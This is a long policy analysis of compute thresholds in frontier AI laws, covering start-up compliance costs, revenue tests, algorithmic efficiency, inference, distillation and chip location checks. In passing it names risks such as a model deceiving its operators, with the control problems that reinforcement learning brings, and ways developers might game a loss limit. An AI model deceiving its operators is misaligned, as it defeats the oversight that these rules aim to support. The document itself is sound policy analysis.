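Writing a safety framework takes a small company almost as much work as a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance requires four full-time employees at $300,000 each, or $1.2 million a year. That is 0.12 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, but 6 per cent of the cost of a $20 million training run, which might be a start-up's main expense. If the start-up had seven employees, the four hires would increase its staff by more than half. SB 53's disclosure duties probably require fewer people, and the yearly outside audits in the FRONTIER Act could cost more.

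Guido Appenzeller invests in AI start-ups for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, he describes seven-person start-ups where most people have doctorates in computer science and nobody knows anything about law. He says they would have to hire someone or pay an outside firm to write an impact report, and competitors would get ahead in the meantime. He also says that some founders, whom he doesn't name, have put off expanding to Europe because its rules are too complicated.

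A licence would be worse for newcomers than a reporting duty, because officials could delay or refuse it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told *Politico* in October 2023 that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that it would entrench existing monopolies. Established companies also know the officials, and CSIS finds that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave regulators their views on all the main American and international frameworks for frontier AI. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023. It may have been sincere about the danger of AI while also expecting to get a licence more easily than its rivals.

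Large companies have often fought these rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and New York's legislators dropped compulsory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. This is evidence against the idea that big companies want regulation to keep competitors out. Even so, rules that hurt large companies can hurt small newcomers more.

### How many models the thresholds cover

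Defenders of compute thresholds reply that no small company uses nearly enough computing power to reach them. Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that costs $21 million, and a run of 10^26 costs $210 million. The lower figure is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI estimates that training it took roughly 3.4 × 10^25 operations. These rental estimates exclude failed experiments and salaries.

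By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models, from 12 developers, that were trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed that threshold. Most of the 12 developers were very large companies, such as Google, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list also included two start-ups, France's Mistral and America's Inflection, but each had raised more than $1 billion by mid-2024.

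Counts of models trained with more than 10^26 operations are less reliable. Epoch AI's list had two, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the second was a guess. In May 2026, CSIS counted three: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list had put GPT-4.5 below the threshold. The true number is almost certainly higher now, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and the largest training runs have kept growing.

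Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training released models, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

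| Models | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, released that year | 15 (6 to 29) | 15 (7 to 35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result by another method, projecting about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts count models, and one developer may release several. Kumar and Manning also include models that nobody will sell in Europe or America. Belfield's "few companies" describes developers above 10^26 much better than those above 10^25, but it will become less accurate every year if the thresholds stay where they are.

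Falling prices have the same effect. Appenzeller calls any fixed number in a law "a time bomb", because AI chips became a thousand times faster in ten years. He exaggerates, since his figure for the H100 applies only to low-precision arithmetic. But Sastry and colleagues reported a slower trend, in which the computation a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. Even at that rate, a training run that costs $210 million today would cost between $7 million and $13 million in ten years, which plenty of start-ups could afford.

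In October 2026, Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute behind the leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. He is right about the number, but Anthropic's framework of June 2026 also had a revenue or spending test, and a bill that keeps that test would leave out nearly every start-up.

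Legislators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule for models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Their data include 11 such models for 2023, which used about 90 per cent of all training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes another moving test, which would cover systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. Either test would free small companies from duties as the frontier advanced. But a model would drop out of the rules because someone else had built a bigger one, even if it was still as dangerous as before. A developer might also be unable to tell whether it was covered, since that would depend on a rival's training run.

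### Andreessen Horowitz's case for revenue

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that legislators who want to spare small companies should set thresholds by revenue. Compute thresholds go out of date, they say, and thresholds based on training cost fail because nobody can say what a model cost. Perault is head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

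The second problem is deciding whose spending to count, since several companies often contribute to one model. Suppose one developer spends $40 million on pre-training and publishes the result, and a start-up spends $10 million refining it. The start-up's model could be said to have cost $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the first developer's spending counts. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's own model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, the research behind it cost millions, and all the contributing research by Meta and DeepSeek cost nearly $1 billion.

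An accounting rule could settle much of this. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would exclude existing open resources, so the start-up above would report $10 million. It would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety research would not push a company over a threshold. But it would count discarded experiments, because developers could otherwise hide much of their spending. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90 per cent of a model's true cost comes before the final run, so counting experiments would bring start-ups over a cost threshold sooner.

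Revenue is easier to measure than compute, and a company with high revenue can pay lawyers. Exempting small businesses this way is also normal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, mentions an American labour law that excuses businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping certain records. Inflation erodes a revenue threshold, but much more slowly than better chips erode a compute threshold.

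Andreessen Horowitz would gain from the change. It has invested in Mistral, xAI and OpenAI, all of which have trained models above 10^25 operations. It also helped to launch Leading the Future, the industry's campaign organisation. The thresholds that Appenzeller and Perault mention with approval include $100 billion in revenue, from a Texas proposal, and the $550 billion cutoff in a federal competition bill. Used as a revenue test in 2025, either figure would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that legislators most wanted to cover.

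Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A revenue threshold would ignore such a company until it started selling, however dangerous its models were.

Appenzeller answers that he sees no clear danger to measure. He argues that models only repeat what is already on the internet and can work alone for a few hours at most, on very simple tasks. Later developments have weakened this argument. CSIS notes that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

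### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would also base regulation on the company, but would use its spending as the test. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

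They compare AI companies with banks. A regulator can approve a drug once, because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A law about the properties of individual models would not address either problem.

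A spending test also gives officials less to interpret. A compute threshold requires them to decide whether to count synthetic data, training runs that crashed and restarted, and models that keep learning after release. If two states decided differently, the same model could be covered in only one of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the technology and is easier for legislators to follow. Their test still needs a definition of AI research. A company might also move spending into a subsidiary or a partner to stay below $1 billion, and a well-run team could build something dangerous for less than that.

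The choice of test matters most for companies in the middle. Imagine a start-up with 30 employees and $20 million in annual revenue. It spent $150 million on AI research last year, including $110 million on compute for its models, and its best model took 2 × 10^25 operations. A large company has $200 billion in revenue, spends $30 billion on AI research and has trained a model with 10^27 operations. The table shows which of them would meet each test:

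| Test | Where it appears | Start-up | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Yes | Yes |
| Model above 10^26 FLOP | SB 53, basic duties | No | Yes |
| Over $5 million of compute on one model and $100 million on all models in a year | Michigan H.B. 4668, a pending bill | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | SB 53, added condition for heavier duties | No | Yes |
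| Research spending above $1 billion | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | No | Yes |

If the start-up's next model uses five times as much compute, it will reach 10^26 operations, the threshold above which SB 53's basic duties apply, whatever the company's revenue. If its product quickly becomes popular, the start-up could pass $500 million in revenue while it still has few employees. Appenzeller says one company reached that annual rate with only tens of employees, about 15 months after it began selling its product. Perault concedes that legislators could reasonably expect such a company to hire a lawyer.

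SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all combine the compute and financial tests, reserving their heavier duties for companies that earn or spend a lot. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft that became the FRONTIER Act had a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, though the bill has none for this lowest tier. The start-ups' complaint is therefore fairly weak against the main American laws, but stronger against the EU's, which has the lowest compute threshold and no financial test.

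California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, would restrict only the biggest developers, by limiting the share of their compute that they may use for AI research. It applies to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in 12 months and trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) because they think it could slow AI development. A start-up below the thresholds could keep using all of its chips for research, so the bill would help newcomers catch up, at least until they reached the thresholds themselves.

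### Concentrated power

Some critics worry less about competition than about who will control very capable AI. Advocates of compute governance share this worry, and Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of their own proposals. Belfield suggests that governments could require companies to accept oversight before accumulating large numbers of chips. The power to withhold chips would give regulators strong leverage over reckless developers, but officials could also use it to favour friendly companies or punish critical ones.

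Much of the concentration already exists without any licences. Five companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 because they had spent more than anyone else. The major AI developers used a smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10 and 15 per cent of the total at that time, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Newcomers can rent some of the rest, though often from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which also make AI models. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to keep growing faster than the world's total.

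Training became less concentrated for a while. In Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-3 accounted for 46 per cent of the compute used for all released models in 2020, while the largest model of 2024 accounted for about 10 per cent. They expected more newcomers to reach the frontier, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples. But most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft in 2024, a year before the forecast appeared. Regulation had little to do with their departure. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and abolishing every compute threshold would not make it cheaper.

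### Public computers

Governments can help by paying for chips for universities and small companies to use. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers access to government and donated computers. The EU opens some of its supercomputers to start-ups through its "AI factories", and California's SB 53 includes plans for a public cluster called CalCompute. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol that cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100.

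Isambard-AI could train a model with 10^25 operations in 54 days if it did nothing else and ran at 40 per cent utilisation. A run of 10^26 operations would take about a year and a half. Meta's Prometheus site had about 140 times as much computing power in May 2026. A public machine to match it would cost around £30 billion at Isambard-AI's price per unit of computing power.

Public computers on today's scale can support research on existing models and help a start-up adapt an open one, but they cannot give the public a rival to OpenAI. Officials also decide who gets the chips, and Whittlestone and colleagues wanted researchers to show that they would use larger amounts of computing power responsibly. That is a mild condition for publicly funded hardware, but some people object to the government having any say over who may use computing power.

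### The right to compute

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to turn that objection into law. The Montana Right to Compute Act protects people's ability to own computing hardware and software and use them for lawful purposes. Any state or local restriction on this that infringes rights to property or free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that limit fundamental rights, and governments often fail it.

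The act allows a good deal of regulation. It counts several interests as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres, such as noise. It also requires a risk management policy from anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure.

A state cap on training compute would probably be hard to defend under Montana's act, since a court would ask whether a milder rule could prevent the same harm. A duty to report very large training runs would be easier to defend, because developers could still carry out the runs. No Montana court has had to decide either question, and the state has no frontier developers.

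The act does not bind Congress, so it has no effect on export controls or the FRONTIER Act. Montana's legislature could also repeal it or make an exception by passing another law. New Hampshire legislators proposed a more durable version, an amendment to the state constitution. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted the idea elsewhere.

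Small developers would gain little from such laws at present, because the European Union, California and New York set the thresholds in force. The right also covers only computing power that someone already has or can pay for, and a company with 100,000 chips has much more to protect than a start-up that rents a few hundred.

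## Whether training compute still indicates what a model can do

Most of the controls described so far assume that the models trained with the most compute are the most capable, and that nobody can build an equally capable model with much less. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed this in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that legislators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker also objected, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*, that thresholds ignore what happens after training, when people can get more out of the same model by running it differently.

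Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified real problems but misdescribed the laws, which mostly use compute as a first filter that regulators can revise. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that registering a model costs a developer very little, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can test models well themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests handling revisions through a panel of experts that meets regularly, and notes that the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

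The reply is convincing for a reporting requirement. It is less convincing for the MIRI draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, because setting that number wrongly would either outlaw a harmless model or permit a dangerous one. Anyone who wants to revise a threshold also needs to know how quickly it goes out of date.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes a training run of 10^26 operations today. If better methods divide the compute needed by a factor r each year, then after t years the same ability takes

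**C = 10^26 / r^t**

If r = 3, three years of progress reduces the figure by a factor of 27, to about 3.7 × 10^24. A model with this ability would then fall below the EU's threshold as well as the American ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s could train it in about three and a half months.

Three well-known estimates of r are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4, and an estimate of about 3 by Gundlach and colleagues. Others have a much wider range. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite 2 to 6, and Barnett cites 3 to 60. The table shows what each rate would do to a requirement of 10^26:

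| Yearly factor r | Where it comes from | After one year | After three years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end in Ellis-Mohr and colleagues | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3 | Gundlach and colleagues; low end in Barnett | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6 | High end in Ellis-Mohr and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
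| 60 | High end in Barnett | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At the highest rate, a training run that now occupies 100,000 H100s for a month would, in three years, take a single H100 about two weeks. The formula assumes that this rate would last all three years, which is hard to believe. But even at the slowest rate, the requirement would fall from the American threshold to the European one in less than three and a half years.

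The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues took the fall in the price of using open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, so their figure measures the cost of running models rather than training them. An estimate based on the cheapest model to reach a given benchmark score will usually be higher, because it also includes gains from better post-training, longer reasoning and imitation of stronger models.

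Better data also weakens the link between training compute and capability. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of each year's public training recipe and each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of only 3.7. The combined reduction is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year, which is slower than any rate in the table. But Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, and they suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models.

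The size of the training run matters because many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small runs but help a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. In his example, a mixture-of-experts design might save about 10 per cent at 10^20 operations but be four times as efficient as a dense model at 10^25. Experiments on small models would then understate progress at the frontier, and applying the frontier's rate of progress to someone with 16 chips would exaggerate how soon that person could catch up.

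### OpenAI's record of its own progress

Outsiders have had to estimate progress from published models, but in November 2026 OpenAI released some of its internal measurements. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should track and share their models' loss after pre-training. He published this figure for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code.

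The figures are for log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower number is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gave to the right token rose from about 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76.

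Most of the improvement in loss since GPT-4 is very recent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, and that the steep fall began with GPT-5.3. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

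Loss depends on compute, data and methods together, and it responds to them slowly, so a loss that falls seven times as fast does not mean that methods improved seven times as fast. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power of 0.05. With that exponent, reducing a loss of 0.9 by 0.022 takes about 1.6 times the original compute, and reducing it by 0.156 takes about 45 times the original compute, or equivalent improvements in data or methods. The exponent comes from ordinary text rather than OpenAI's code, so these figures are very rough, but they suggest that the change in 2026 was very large.

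The loss figures alone are not enough to work out how much of that change came from efficiency. If OpenAI had used five times as much compute, better data and methods would account for a factor of 9. If it had used thirty times as much, they would account for a factor of only 1.5. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks a delayed increase in compute explains much of the jump. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of research and a series of larger training runs arrived almost together. If so, the rate of change since February would be a poor basis for predicting the years ahead.

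The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the loss. Toby Ord, an effective altruist philosopher, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why two capability indices kept to their earlier trend while loss improved faster than before. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most benchmarks let a model write out its reasoning before it answers.

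### More computing for each answer

Models with about the same loss can differ considerably in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 capability scores of 127 and 149, although their loss after pre-training was about the same. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. A law can include reinforcement learning in a model's training compute, as the FRONTIER Act would. But no training total includes the compute people later use to get better answers from the finished model.

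Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish two ways of using it. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can make many separate attempts, from which software picks the best or the most common answer. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts is right is

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

A model that solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when a computer can check it (for example, by running a program the model has written) and hard for most other questions. Real attempts are also not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In practice, accuracy often rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so each further improvement takes far more compute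 than the last.

The amounts of computation are still tiny compared with training. Fifty attempts of 50,000 tokens each by Llama 3.1-405B would take about 2 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could perform in less than an hour and a half. Training the model took about 19 million times as many operations.

Ansari finds that both the AI Act and Biden's order set their thresholds without accounting for inference. He suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and nobody knows how generally longer reasoning can replace training compute.

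Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of its four measures of ability around the time reasoning models appeared. Companies also began using much more reinforcement learning in those months, so the finding doesn't show how much each change contributed. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such tasks.

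Controls on hardware can still apply to some heavy use of inference. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, the user may need a cluster big enough for governments to find. A register of large clusters might identify that user, even though a law covering only training would not.

### Learning from a stronger model

Developers can also make a small model much better by training it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The stronger model, or teacher, writes worked solutions to many problems, and the developer trains the smaller model, or student, to predict that text as it would any other. The student therefore benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, which may have been vast.

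Suppose Llama 3.1-405B generates 10 billion tokens of solutions to train a student model with 8 billion parameters. Generating them takes two operations per parameter for each token, or about 8.1 × 10^21 in total. Training the student on them takes six operations per parameter for each token, or about 4.8 × 10^20. Together these are about 1/4,400 of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. The EU's method would count the compute used to generate the solutions, as synthetic data, and the compute used for the student's original training, but not the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

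A model can be improved with even less compute. Researchers made s1 by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning that a Google model had written. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation of the chips, this took roughly 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold.

Distillation has limits as a way around compute controls. The teacher model must be trained first, usually in a very large run, and the student normally remains weaker than its teacher outside the subjects it has practised. A compute threshold can therefore cover the first model with a new ability but miss the distilled models that follow. The protection is shorter-lived if the developer publishes the teacher's weights or lets customers collect large numbers of its answers.

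*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that neither American nor European regulators have a technical way to tell whether a developer has used distillation to stay below a threshold. Spreading training over many small sites could also weaken the controls, because no single site would look large enough to matter.

### Why the largest developers stay ahead

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, looked like strong evidence for Hooker. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 did not continue that pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

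According to Epoch AI, this was a temporary choice. New post-training methods were producing large gains cheaply, and applying them to a bigger model would have taken more time, testing and experiments than OpenAI wanted. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute again. The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is consistent with a return to larger runs, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year. Companies rarely publish their totals, so outsiders cannot confirm that the best models of late 2026 used the most compute. But the leading companies would be unlikely to spend so much on chips if they could get the same results without them.

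More efficient methods help these companies too. A developer with a hundred times as many chips can adopt the same published improvement and train a model that is still far ahead. If improvements work best at large scale, as Davidson says many do, the larger developer's advantage may even grow. Patel and Han argue that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, since training at that scale used to become unstable or run out of memory. They compare early models to sailboats and current ones to container ships, which are no faster but can carry far more.

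If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for a fixed ability falls to a third each year, then after three years an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 3.7 × 10^24. The largest runs would have grown from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^28 operations, about 3,400 times what the old ability would then need. Large developers would be far ahead of everyone else, but many more people could afford to train a model with the old ability. Training compute is therefore still a good guide to which companies are at the frontier, which is all that laws requiring frontier developers to report need. It is a poor guide to what a given number of operations can produce, which a permanent cap on dangerous abilities would have to rely on.

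### Proposed repairs

The main proposals for repairing compute thresholds each address a different weakness:

| Repair | What it would improve | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Stops cheaper chips from bringing small companies under the law | Misses abilities that now take less compute |
| Lower the threshold | Follows a dangerous ability as methods improve | Covers more developers every year |
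| Adjust for efficiency | Treats better methods as extra compute | Nobody agrees on the rate |
| Test capabilities | Measures what the model can do | Tests come late and miss some dangers |
| Limit loss | Reflects compute, data and methods together | Ignores improvements after pre-training |
| Count inference | Covers reasoning at the time of use | Hard to measure without watching users |

On the assumptions above, a legislature that wants early warning of new dangers would have to raise a threshold of 10^26 by a factor of 125 over three years to keep covering only the largest runs. If it wanted to keep a known danger from spreading, it would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 27 over the same period to keep covering models with the same ability. Heim and Koessler add that the right level also depends on how well society can cope, so a threshold could rise if hospitals, power companies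 and others became better at withstanding attacks.

Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations in a training run by a factor that accounts for better methods. This would solve the problem in principle, but a regulator would have to choose the factor. Over three years, the lowest and highest rates of improvement Barnett cites produce factors that differ 8,000-fold. Companies would have an incentive to argue for whichever rate kept their models below the threshold.

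Capability tests avoid the argument about rates, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats them only as a complement to compute thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* opposes making tests the main threshold because they cannot cover every danger an advanced model might pose. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for instance, would not show that it was unusually good at deceiving its operators.

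Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A loss limit would tighten automatically as methods improved, because a more efficient training run reaches a given loss with less compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis than compute alone because efficiency seems to account for so much of recent progress.

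Loss also has serious drawbacks. Companies use different data and different tokens, so their figures are not directly comparable. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, so nobody can say where a safe limit would be. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response and welcomed the discussion, but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to work harder on reinforcement learning, which brings its own problems of control. Companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

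Companies might also cheat on a loss limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Thomas Larsen, who once defended an exam-score threshold as director of the Center for AI Policy, and his co-authors think a loss limit would be better than nothing, but they prefer other ways of slowing development and would use loss only as one part of a larger scheme.

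Counting inference would address what Ansari considers the most important omission. He lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that major companies already sell or run technology that could support fifteen of them. None would be adequate against a government determined to evade it, and the measures work poorly for models people run on their own computers. They also threaten privacy much more than counting training operations does, because they may require a company to examine what individual users ask.

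Total inference compute would be a misleading measure of what a model can do, because it would mostly reflect the model's popularity. A chatbot that answers a billion easy questions uses far more compute than one that spends a week designing a pathogen. Regulators could instead require developers to test each model with as much inference compute as a wealthy customer could buy. Those tests would show what the model can do when it has time to reason, without anyone reading its users' questions.

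## Whether chips can be monitored in practice

Regulators who set a sensible threshold still have to find out who has crossed it. They need to know where the chips are, what they are running and how many operations they have performed, and a government checking a rival cannot take the rival's word for any of this. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester sorts 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to working. Some fall into more than one category, depending on the version:

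| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | A product or working prototype exists | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no new research | Location checks by software, a chip register, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, hardware off-switches |
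| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. The simplest ones are useful to a national regulator, which can demand a cloud company's records and punish anyone who falsifies them, but an inspector from a rival country has no such power. Physical inspections are the main exception to this pattern, since they need no new technology and MIRI's draft treaty relies on them heavily. But they take a lot of staff, and a periodic visit reveals little about the weeks in between.

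### Where a chip is

Satellite navigation is not much use for tracking AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are not secure enough against faking. The leading proposal times a message instead:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message that nobody could have predicted.
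2. The chip signs the message with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and records how long the reply took.
4. The delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Servers elsewhere can repeat the test to narrow the area.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

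**d = 200,000 × t / 2**

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, a chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, would take about 20 milliseconds to respond, so a 10-millisecond response rules out Hainan. That response cannot show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, but an official looking for chips smuggled into China may not need to know that.

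A fast reply can show that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is harder to interpret. If the network is congested or the route indirect, a chip in the same city could take 50 milliseconds to answer, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate further.

*ai compute governance verifying ai chip location*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that a chip is within 100 km of a server if it replies within 6 milliseconds. This assumes a delay typical of slower connections. At the full speed of fibre, the chip could be 600 km away, and a regulator who wants proof has to use that figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, calls the method's precision relatively low. The low precision matters most near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a reply in under two milliseconds to show that the chip is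 not in China.

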